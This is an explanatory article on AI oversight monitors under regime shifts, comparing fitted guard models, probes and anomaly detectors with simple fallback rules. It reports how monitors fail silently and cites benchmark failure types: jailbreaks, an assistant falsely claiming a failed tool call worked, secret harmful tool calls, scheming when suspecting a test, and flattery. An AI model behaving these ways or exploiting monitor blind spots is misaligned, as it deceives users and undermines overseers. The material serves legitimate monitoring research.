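# Falling back to simple untuned rules when AI oversight systems face regime shifts

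## What an oversight system is, and what a regime shift does to it

An oversight system is software that judges an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions so that people or training can correct them. Most are fitted systems, meaning that developers estimate their parameters or thresholds from past data, usually examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. This works while new cases resemble the old ones, but may stop working after an abrupt change in conditions. One response, familiar from forecasting and control engineering, is to fall back to a simpler rule chosen in advance.

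The decision to fall back usually rests on poor information. Suppose a company adds a feature to its chatbot on Monday, and by Tuesday the conversations look different. The software that screens them still flags about as many as it did last week. People will need days or weeks to produce reliable labels of which conversations were harmful. Someone has to decide on Tuesday whether to keep trusting the fitted system, but every measurement of its accuracy dates from before Monday.

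### Monitors, reward models and anomaly detectors

A monitor flags unsafe behaviour during deployment. It may be a guard model, which is a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one computes a weighted sum of the activations for each word-piece in the prompt, averages these sums and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold triggers a countermeasure. Both the weights and the threshold come from past data. The researchers fitted the weights to labelled prompts and chose the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of false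 alarms and misses on a second labelled set.

A reward model scores outputs so that developers can train another model to produce outputs that score higher. It is typically trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The score often goes straight into training, so no threshold is needed, and the trained model can inherit errors in the score.

An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike those seen before, whether or not they are harmful. Its developers fit a reference distribution, which is a statistical description of normal data, and set a cut-off for how far from normal is too far. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an anomaly detector and a guard model disagree. In the training data, every call to an outside tool succeeds, and the labels mark those conversations as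 safe. In a later conversation, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model passes the conversation because tool calls were always safe in training, while the anomaly detector flags it because the error message is new. Harmless inputs can also be unfamiliar, however, so the detector may flag them too. To measure this, Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

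A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so developers often fix one and report the other. Feng and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed them, and then compare recall.

### Abrupt change and gradual drift

A regime is a stretch of time in which conditions hold steady. *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023), a guide for psychologists who survey people repeatedly in daily life, uses the word for intervals separated by sudden changes in a series' average or dynamics, such as the periods before and during COVID. A regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in the conditions that produced the data a system was fitted to. A one-hour burst of odd traffic doesn't count,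 because it ends before anyone can usefully switch to a fallback.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines abrupt drift precisely. At each moment, inputs X and labels y come from some joint distribution. A drift in that distribution starts at one point in the data stream and ends at another, and its width is the distance between them. An abrupt drift has width zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist for a while, with more and more cases coming from the new one. In an incremental drift, a single condition changes continuously.

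The distinction between gradual drift and an abrupt break matters because the usual remedy for drift, refitting on a window of recent data, works poorly at a break. The window mixes cases from two regimes, so the refitted model describes neither. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows a coefficient dropping from 0.45 to 0.10 in a single step, which a smoothing method spreads over roughly a decade on each side. Whether a change counts as gradual or abrupt also depends on how often a team refits. A week-long change is gradual for a team that retrains every hour on fresh labels but abrupt for one that retrains every quarter.

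### Four things that can change

The inputs can change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. Part of the reason is that when a probe averages over the whole prompt, one harmful paragraph in a hundred pages hardly moves the average. A product update that lets users attach whole documents could cause this shift overnight.

The share of harmful cases can change. In January 2026 users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, turned a new image-editing feature to making pictures of undressed women and children on a mass scale, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of the posts most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. If the harmful share of some traffic rises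 from one in a thousand to two in five, a monitor with exactly the same recall misses 400 times as many harmful cases. (The Grok episode was also a change in inputs. Real shifts seldom come one at a time.)

What counts as harmful can change while the traffic stays the same. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate content took effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). If a monitor's training labels had treated some of that content as permissible, those labels became wrong on that date, even though the content had not changed. A similar mismatch can exist without any change in the law. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) notes that a safety classifier's decisions reflect the policy in its training labels, which may differ from the policy its user wants. *Binary Quantification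 and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in the relation between inputs and labels the hardest type of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind.

Finally, companies update their models, and an activation probe is trained on the internals of one particular model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes left unchanged often degrade after fine-tuning (further training on new data) but rarely after quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision). Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the model's activations, but in a slightly different direction from the one the original probes used.

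A system or rule that copes with one of these changes may not cope with the others. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue this for agents that learn by trial and error, because the ranking of methods across the benchmarks they examined depended on which component had shifted. There is no obvious reason to expect oversight systems to be different.

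### Why the failure is silent

A stale classifier keeps returning scores between 0 and 1, without the error a crashed server would return. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, and that periodic offline evaluation may find it only after days or weeks. The wait is longer in other fields. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls it a "blind period" and says that in card fraud it lasts until customers report charges they did not make, while in medicine it can last years.

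Unlabelled traffic is plentiful, but in general it cannot replace labels for estimating a classifier's accuracy after a shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this. Accuracy depends on p(y|X), the probability that an input of a given kind is harmful, and even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs does not determine that probability after the shift. In the paper's example, inputs fall into two overlapping clusters, one for each class, and one cluster then becomes fuller. Harmful cases may have become more common while each class looks the same as before, or people may be sending different inputs while the chance that any given input is harmful is unchanged. The new inputs are identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs. An assumption about which kind of shift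 occurred makes the estimate possible again, so the proof only rules out a method that works for every shift.

Solozobov found the same limit in an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free warning signs caught every change that Solozobov injected into the inputs, but missed the change in which the relationship between inputs and fraud shifted while the input distribution stayed the same. Fraudsters have an incentive to produce the second kind of change, and so do people trying to get past a guard model.

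The classifier's own confidence is a weak guide too. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and then added noise to the embeddings. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell to chance, while its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. This kind of classifier divides the embeddings with a boundary and assigns high confidence to points far from it. The noise moved points across the boundary but left them no closer to it. The noise was artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real model updates may move embeddings differently, so the experiment is better evidence that confidence can mislead than of how often it does.

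A statistical guarantee from before the shift does not carry over. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that a classifier's accepted cases meet a standard such as at least 90% correct. A certificate holds only for the distribution that supplied the test sample, so a new certificate requires new labels. If 95% of accepted cases are in fact correct, an 80% chance of certifying a single group requires 179 labelled cases. If there are fifty groups to certify and the true rate is 91%, it requires 13,407 for each group.

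### Untuned rules

An untuned rule has few or no parameters estimated from past data. Forecasters use "last value", which predicts that tomorrow's figure will equal today's, and equal weighting, which averages several forecasts (or several monitors' scores) without estimating which is more reliable. An exact answer check compares a model's answer with a known solution or runs a program against its tests. A fixed limit might allow an AI agent to send at most twenty emails an hour. Random sampling sends, say, one transcript in a hundred to a human reviewer, whatever it contains. The bluntest rule is to halt the AI system until someone has checked it.

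Whether a fixed limit is untuned depends on where its number came from. A limit of twenty emails an hour is untuned if the company chose it based on how much damage it could tolerate. If someone chose it because last year's misbehaving agents sent twenty-five, it is a fitted threshold with one parameter and can become outdated like any other.

The condition that starts a fallback is its trigger. The simple rule can then either replace the fitted system or be added to it, so that either one may flag a case.

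### Simple, untuned, quick to adapt, cautious

People tend to recommend fallback rules because they are "simple", a word that often covers four different properties. A rule is simple if a person can state it in full and work out what it will do. It is untuned if its parameters do not depend on past data. It adapts quickly if a few new observations can change its output. It is cautious if it tends to flag or stop when a case is doubtful.

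A rule can have one of these properties without another. The toxicity classifier of Sahoo and colleagues is about as simple as classifiers get, but all of its roughly one thousand weights came from training data. A proof checker, which tests each step of a mathematical proof, is a complicated program with nothing estimated from data. Last value and equal weights are both simple and untuned, but last value adapts after a single observation and equal weights never adapts. Halting is as cautious as a rule can be, while reviewing one random transcript in a hundred leaves the other ninety-nine unread. An operator can make a guard model more cautious by lowering its threshold, but the model still depends just as much on its old training data.

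This confusion leads to errors when people apply evidence from one field to another. If a last-value forecast beats a fitted one after a break, the reason may be that it adapts faster. If so, the result doesn't support using a fixed limit, which is also untuned but never adapts.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented and stay the same throughout. A guard model screens 100,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful. A regime shift lowers its recall but does not change its false positive rate. A simple rule is also available, and its performance is the same before and after the shift.

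| | Guard model, before the shift | Guard model, after the shift | Simple rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 35% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Reviewing a flagged transcript costs 1 unit, and missing a harmful one costs 200.

The operator of this guard model would see the number of flagged transcripts fall from 1,079 a day (80 harmful and 999 harmless) to 1,034 (35 harmful and 999 harmless) after the shift. Chance alone moves the daily total by about 32 in either direction, so a drop of 45 on a single day would look normal. Over two weeks the drop would stand out if nothing else changed, but a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.05% would be enough to hide it.

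Reviewers who read the flagged transcripts would notice more, because the number of harmful ones they find would fall from 80 a day to 35. But they would also find 35 if the guard model were working as well as ever and harmful traffic had fallen from 100 transcripts a day to about 44. Telling the two explanations apart takes thousands of random reviews of unflagged transcripts, because about one in 1,500 of those is harmful if the guard model has failed, compared with about one in 11,000 if harmful traffic has fallen.

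## When a simple rule forecasts better than a fitted model after a break

Forecasters can check a prediction for Wednesday as soon as Wednesday's figure arrives, while the operator of a guard model may wait weeks for labels. Forecasting therefore has a long record of comparisons between simple rules and fitted models, both in calm periods and after abrupt breaks. The simple rules often forecast better, but not always because of the break, and the reason matters to anyone applying the result to an oversight system.

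### The break-even point

Suppose a daily figure fluctuates around a mean μ, with noise that is independent from day to day and has standard deviation s. An analyst with plenty of data fits a model that predicts μ every day. The model's only error is that day's noise, so its expected squared error is s².

Then the mean moves by d and stays there. The model still predicts μ, so it misses by d plus the noise, and its expected squared error is s² + d² every day until someone refits it.

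The last-value rule forecasts that today's figure will equal yesterday's. Within a regime, its error is today's noise minus yesterday's. The two are independent, each with variance s², so the expected squared error is 2s². On the first day after the shift, yesterday's figure still comes from the old regime, so the error also includes the shift d, and the expected squared error is 2s² + d². From the second day on, both figures contain the shift, which cancels out, and the expected squared error returns to 2s².

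So from the second day, the last-value rule beats the fitted model only if 2s² is less than s² + d², which means d must exceed s. The table gives expected squared errors in units of s² for a small shift and a large one.

| | Fitted model | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 1 | 2 |
| d = 0.5s, first day | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| d = 0.5s, each later day | 1.25 | 2 |
| d = 2s, first day | 5 | 6 |
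| d = 2s, each later day | 5 | 2 |

After a shift of half a standard deviation, the model still forecasts better than the last-value rule for as long as the regime lasts, even though it has the mean wrong. After a shift of two standard deviations, the last-value rule does slightly worse on the first day, but by the end of the second its total expected squared error is lower, at 8s² against the model's 10s².

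The rule also adds s² to the squared error on every calm day. At d = 2s, each later day on which it replaces a stale forecast removes 3s², enough to offset the added error from three calm days. If breaks are rare, using the last value every day will produce more error overall than the fitted model, but switching to it after a break can produce less if the forecaster notices the break in time.

The fitted model forecasts better when a change lasts only one day. Both methods miss the spike, but last value also misses the next day because it predicts that the spike will continue. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (2015) derives the forecast errors caused by such one-period impulses, measurement errors and lasting shifts, because a forecaster often can't tell which of these the newest figure contains.

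The result also depends on the assumption of independent noise. If neighbouring days have a correlation of ρ, the error of last value falls to 2s²(1 − ρ), and the rule beats the fitted model once d² exceeds (1 − 2ρ)s². At a correlation of one half, that threshold is zero. But this comparison favours the rule unfairly. A competent analyst would have included the correlation in the fitted model, so when a simple rule wins, it is worth checking how good the fitted model was.

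### Location shifts in economics

Economists call a change in the mean a location shift. Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of forecast failure around such shifts in the late 1990s, partly to explain why simple methods kept doing well in forecasting competitions. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* (Hendry, 2004) applies the theory to equilibrium-correction models, a class that includes most econometric models. Such a model contains an estimate of a long-run relationship, such as how much money people hold relative to their spending, and predicts that departures from it will shrink.

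When the equilibrium moves, the model still measures deviations from the old one and predicts a return to it. Its forecasts then tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Starting each forecast from the latest observation does not help, because the model still contains the old equilibrium.

Hendry illustrates the size of the problem with numbers based on British money holdings. The equilibrium shifts by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, holdings close a tenth of the gap each period, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5%. The model's forecast of next period's growth is off by 5 percentage points, more than three standard deviations. After one period of the new regime, a rule that predicts the same growth as last period is off by only half a percentage point on average.

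The drawback is that the rule, like last value in the calculation above, doubles the variance of the unpredictable part of the error. Its other advantage, which the calculation leaves out, is that the latest observed change already reflects every influence on the series, including those the economist forgot or could not measure. Hendry shows that the naive rule can beat a model that omits an important and persistent influence, even without a break. If a break comes after the forecast, the rule and the model miss by the same amount on average.

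### Estimation error and equal weights

The break-even calculation assumed that the fitted model used the exact old mean. Real estimates contain errors, which give simple rules an advantage even without a break. When an analyst fits a linear model with k parameters to n observations, errors in the parameters add roughly ks²/n to the expected squared error of a new prediction (more when n is close to k). A rule without parameters avoids this added error but is usually biased because it ignores useful information. If its bias is b, the rule forecasts better when b² is smaller than ks²/n.

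A break increases estimation error because the analyst can estimate the new parameters only from observations made in the new regime. With daily data, an analyst who refits the day after a break has only one such observation.

The best-known evidence on estimation error comes from investing. An investor can try to calculate the best portfolio from each asset's expected return and how the returns vary together. For 25 assets, this requires estimating 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. Or the investor can split the money equally among the assets, which requires no estimates.

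DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio-choice models with a rule that gives every asset equal weight. Across seven datasets, no model consistently beat equal weights on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), on how much a risk-averse investor would value the returns, or on the amount of trading required. They estimated that, with parameters typical of US shares, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of history for 25 assets, and 6,000 for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal weights. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Even 3,000 months is 250 years, and returns over that long a period are unlikely to all come from one regime.

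*1/N*, an earlier version of the paper (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), gives an example of how a small estimation error can produce a large error in the portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimising formula puts 635% of the money into the first asset and minus 535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. The formula treats the two assets as near-perfect substitutes, so a one-point difference in return looks like an almost riskless profit. Equal weights are exactly right in this example, but even when they are quite wrong, they can do less damage than the formula's weights do here.

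DeMiguel and colleagues also found that optimising should beat equal weights when the history is long, the assets are few, and the best possible portfolio is much better than the equal-weight one. They meant equal weights as a benchmark and did not recommend them as a strategy.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Using ten-year windows, they found that the original strategies had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than equal weights in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in the original study. About seven would be expected by chance at the significance level they used. No strategy beat equal weights on every dataset. For example, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance had a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 on one dataset and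 −0.33 on another, while equal weights had 0.19 on both.

More of the fitted strategies beat equal weights over two decades with two large crises, although those crises should have helped equal weights if they had done well because of breaks. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to higher volatility, which can make optimising more worthwhile. Since equal weights never adapt, their success is evidence about estimation error and should not count as evidence about regime shifts.

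More data helped, as we would expect if estimation error were hurting the results. On a set of industry portfolios, the standard optimising method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 with ten-year windows and 0.39 when Gelmini and Uberti let it use all the earlier data. Equal weights had 0.22. Estimating fewer things helped too. A strategy that spreads risk equally across the assets beat equal weights on three of six datasets with ten-year windows, more than any other strategy did. It uses estimated covariances but no expected returns, and DeMiguel and colleagues had found that errors in expected returns cause most of the harm. Gelmini and Uberti cite eight papers published since 2010 that look for ways to beat equal weights, including Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) and Yuan and Zhou (2022), and describe the debate as far from over.

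*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on 163 teams that competed in real time against simple benchmarks from March 2022 to February 2023. Every four weeks, teams could revise a portfolio and a forecast of which of five groups, ranked by return, each of 100 shares and funds would fall into. The forecasting benchmark gave each asset a 20% chance of landing in each group, and the investment benchmark weighted all assets equally. Only 23.3% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark, 28.8% beat the investment benchmark after adjusting for risk, and 6.7% beat both. None of the teams that beat both improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%.

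These results depend on the choice of simple rule. In *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024) found that 28% of the M6 teams earned more than the equal-weight portfolio, but 69% matched or beat the S&P 500, an index that gives larger US companies more weight. They also point out that a contest with big prizes rewards risks that a professional investor would avoid.

Financial returns are extremely hard to predict because prices already reflect much of what people know, so a fitted model's departures from equal weights are mostly noise. The guard model in the running example has learned a strong signal, so replacing it with a rule that ignores that signal would reduce accuracy much more than it would in finance, at least until the shift.

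### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a fitted model that faced a break when swine flu spread in 2009. Google's engineers had chosen 45 variables from 50 million search queries to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu peaked in winter, and it missed the 2009 outbreak. Google expanded it to about 160 variables, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015 after two more updates.

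*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only the latest weekly report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu will be the same this week as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends was off by 0.38.

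This comparison used the CDC's final figures. The agency revises its reports, so someone applying the rule at the time would have had only the first release. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis for the weeks where they could obtain first releases. The rule kept most of its lead, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. However, a fitted model had the lowest error in this check, at 0.24. It was a regression on last week's figure with two parameters, which the researchers updated every week.

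They also tried a rule that copies the figure from a year earlier. It is as simple as the last-value rule and also has no fitted parameters, but it missed the swine flu, and its average error was 0.73, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. Simplicity alone therefore does not explain why last week's figure was a good forecast.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest some reasons for the result. Google's model had learned to associate flu with winter, and news coverage led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. The model's first two versions also became less accurate over time, while the error of the last-value rule stayed fairly constant because the rule has no fitted parameters to become outdated.

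Predicting whether customers will buy again resembles a monitor's task because it involves sorting cases into two classes. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that a past customer would buy again only if the last purchase was within nine months. In tests by Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008), this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model fitted to the first half of the data. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model were equally accurate. The rule is not completely untuned, because the nine months came from the managers' experience, and nothing in the comparison points to a regime shift. But the results show that a crude cut-off can classify as well as a fitted model when most of the signal is in one variable.

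### Simplicity or adaptability

Jennifer Castle, an Oxford economist who works in the tradition of Clements and Hendry, accepts the flu result but argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability when they explain it. A last-value forecast does well after a shift in the mean because it reflects the new mean after one period. A model that always predicts the same constant is even simpler, but it is useless for most series.

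Castle adds that the last-value rule cannot forecast an epidemic in its exponential phase. If cases double every week, the rule predicts half the true number every week. A steady rise of b per period adds b² to the rule's squared error each period. The break-even calculation favors the last-value rule partly because it assumes that the series jumps once and then stays level.

Castle cites the winner of M4, an earlier competition with 100,000 series and 61 forecasting methods, as an example of a complex method that forecasts well. Slawek Smyl's winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight. Smyl trained parts of the model across many series at once, which reduces estimation error because each series no longer has to supply all the data for its own parameters. Castle also denies that large models must overfit. If an analyst starts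 with 10,000 irrelevant candidate variables and keeps only those that pass a significance test at 0.0001, about one will pass by chance.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, answer that they never claimed simple models are always better. They argue that forecasters should match the model to the situation, and that simple rules tend to suit unstable ones. They agree that Castle's analysis explains why last value recovers after a shift. They also point out that a rule with no free parameters can't overfit, while Google's model failed even though Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45. That example is weak evidence about overfitting, because the flu season was also unlike any in the model's training data, and no selection test protects against that.

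They also offer a simple rule for trends, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. On the flu data, it was slightly more accurate than last value by average absolute error and slightly less accurate by percentage error. The small difference makes sense because following a trend amplifies noise. With independent noise of standard deviation s, the trend rule has an expected squared error of 6s², three times that of last value in a stable regime, so it does better only when the series moves by more than 2s per period.

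Castle seems to be right about the mechanism. The year-old flu figure, which is simple but does not adapt, did badly, while the two-parameter regression, which is less simple but uses the latest figure, did at least as well as last value. Katsikopoulos and colleagues are right that having zero parameters is an advantage when data are scarce, but this is the same estimation-error argument, which would apply even without a break.

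Recent forecasting models make it easier to separate the two properties. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters. It was trained on a huge collection of other series and forecasts a new series from its history without refitting. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compares it with standard statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. One process jumped by ten standard deviations about 70% of the way through the history, which tested whether a method would forecast from the new level or drift back to the old one. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every combination of process and history length, including those with the jump. Each standard method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method in at least one combination, although the largest failures came from very short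 seasonal histories and were unrelated to breaks.

A very complex model can cope with a large break if its forecasts depend strongly on recent data. Pretrained models also beat naive rules in ordinary conditions. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM-3's errors on short-horizon tests were 51% to 70% as large as those of a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. But Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that it had no advantage over simple benchmarks for products that sell only occasionally, and over longer horizons it forecast a decline in a series that stayed flat.

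Complex models without that breadth of training do less well. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees on M4 data. A classical statistical baseline had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations of data frequency and history length. When only a few dozen observations were available, the network did up to 34% better if they first trained it on artificial series. The problem is again estimation error, remedied here with outside data instead of a simpler rule.

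### Forecasting COVID-19 cases

The pandemic tested Castle's warning about exponential growth on a large scale. The CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a research consortium, collected weekly predictions from dozens of teams. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers one to four weeks ahead.

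Their baseline predicted that cases would stay at last week's level. This central forecast was untuned, but the width of the uncertainty range around it was estimated from how far earlier figures had differed from the same kind of prediction. The score they used rewards close, precise forecasts and penalises ranges that don't contain the outcome.

At the level of states and territories, 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline. At the national level, 11 did. (Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, but these counts don't support that, and in their discussion they write that few did.)

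Many teams were far too confident during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when public health officials most needed a forecast. Their 95% intervals should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but did so less than 50% of the time.

The baseline forecast a flat line, yet it beat most teams both when the wave was rising and when it was falling. Lopez and colleagues conclude that it did so only because it stated more uncertainty around that line. This fits Castle's argument, since the last-value rule did not predict the growth. It also got the direction wrong, but its wider range was more likely to include what happened. A team could have had the same benefit by keeping its model and widening its intervals. A simple rule considered as a fallback may therefore score well because it states more uncertainty, and widening a fitted system's intervals is often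 easier than replacing the system.

Combining the models worked better than choosing between a model and the baseline. The Hub's main ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts, and it beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. Another Hub ensemble gave more weight to teams with better past results, but it did no better than the plain median, probably because there was too little history to estimate the weights well, as with portfolios. For the same reason, equal weights are a candidate when an operator has several monitors to combine.

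The only model that did better than the median ensemble was also an ensemble, and its developers set the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's performance. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how well it would have forecast the next two surges.

The median ensemble beat the baseline but was still unreliable. In November 2020 its 95% intervals for the following week contained the true figure in fewer than half of the states and territories. After similar failures in later surges, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted was the worst, with the true figure outside the interval in most locations at every horizon. In this case the sensible fallback was to publish no forecast and rely on other indicators.

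Teams forecast deaths better than cases, and most beat the baseline on deaths. Reported cases rise before deaths do, which gave the teams an early signal that they lacked when forecasting cases. There is less reason to replace a fitted model with a simple rule when the model uses another variable that signals the shift in advance.

### When to expect the simple rule to win

The size of the shift is only part of the answer, because a rule can adapt only as fast as data arrive, and a stale model does harm only until someone repairs it. Both can be added to the break-even calculation. Suppose figures reach the forecaster k days late, where k = 1 means that yesterday's figure is available, and someone successfully refits the model m days after the break. During those m days the stale model accumulates an expected squared error of m(s² + d²). The last-value rule accumulates 2ms², plus d² for each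 of the first k days, when it still sees only the old regime. If m is greater than k, the rule has the lower total when

d²/s² > m/(m − k).

With yesterday's figure available and a refit after 30 days, the rule beats the fitted model if the shift is barely larger than one standard deviation. If figures arrive a week late and the refit takes ten days, the shift must exceed 1.8 standard deviations. If the refit comes as soon as the first new figure is available to the rule, the rule cannot beat the fitted model. Most oversight systems have delayed labels, which weakens the case for rules that adapt by copying recent outcomes. But the same delay also holds up refitting, so it does not justify leaving the fitted system in place.

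The formula also assumes that the level jumps once and then stays stable. If the level is trending instead, a rule that follows trends is more suitable, provided the noise is small enough. If the shift is only a brief spike, no change is needed. Estimation error favours the simple rule when the fitted model has many parameters and few relevant observations, even if nothing has shifted.

It is hard to tell from a quick look at the data whether a series meets these conditions. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation of series to predict when pretrained forecasters would beat classical ones. It was right 40% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 53% of the time.

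A rule that adapts quickly to a break can forecast better than a stale model but be worse for raising alarms. In the running example, the daily count of flagged transcripts drops by 45, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and the last-value rule soon forecasts it better. Suppose the operator uses the forecast to raise an alarm when the count looks wrong. The last-value rule is off by 45 on the first day, which is no more than its typical error, and after that its forecasts follow the lower count. The stale forecast stays off by 45 every day, so the operator can eventually see the gap.

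The simple rule in the example never adapts, so the success of last-value forecasting is little evidence of how well the rule will work. It overtakes the guard model only because the guard model gets worse. The value of such a rule therefore depends on how much a monitor's recall falls when conditions change.

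## What monitors and anomaly detectors lose under distribution shift

Researchers cannot easily measure how much recall a commercial guard model loses in new conditions, because its developers have trained it on almost every known failure. A fair test needs failures the monitor has not seen, and once researchers publish some, developers can add them to the next version's training data. The clearest measurements therefore come from monitors that researchers trained themselves on data they controlled.

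### Failures missing from the training data

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark in May 2026 called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the models would flag those failures.

Some failures start with an unusual prompt. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In "missing tools", the assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists or that a failed call worked. In "hidden tool calls", it secretly uses a tool to do harm, such as sending a user's data to a third party. Insecure code is programming help that contains security holes. Other failures are strange answers to ordinary prompts. The assistant may scheme (it reasons that it could be under test and plans harm for later), flatter the user at the expense of the truth, or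 try to control what the user does.

Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the monitors' training data for each failure. It usually reported matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. The monitors' base models had probably been trained on text containing such behaviour, but Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what to treat as unsafe mainly from later training.

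A guard model built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, with its false positive rate on familiar conversations fixed at 1%. On the seven unseen failures, it caught an average of 31.3%, ranging from 82.7% for controlling answers to zero for insecure code. This drop is larger than the one in the running example, from 80% to 35%. But the training set was narrow and the failures were chosen to be unlike it, so a commercial guard model would probably lose less in a typical shift.

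More varied training data helped with some failures. When Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the failures and tested it on the seventh, recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code reached only 2%. An ensemble of five guard models, which took the highest of their scores, did slightly worse than a single one because the scores were highly correlated.

### How the two anomaly detectors work

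Feng and colleagues then added anomaly detectors to the guard model. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They trained a language model to predict the safe training conversations one word-piece at a time. Given a new conversation, this model assigns a probability to each successive word-piece. If every probability is 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. High perplexity suggests that the conversation is unlike the training data.

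The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a cloud of earlier points, taking the shape of the cloud into account. Feng and colleagues ran the safe training conversations through the guard model and recorded the activations in its last hidden layer at the final word-piece. From these they computed the average activations μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A new conversation with activations h gets the score

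√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

For a single activation, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several activations, unusual combinations also raise the score. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A conversation in which both equal 2 scores 2.1, because the two often rise together. If one equals 2 and the other −2, the score is 8.9, although each value is as far from its average as before.

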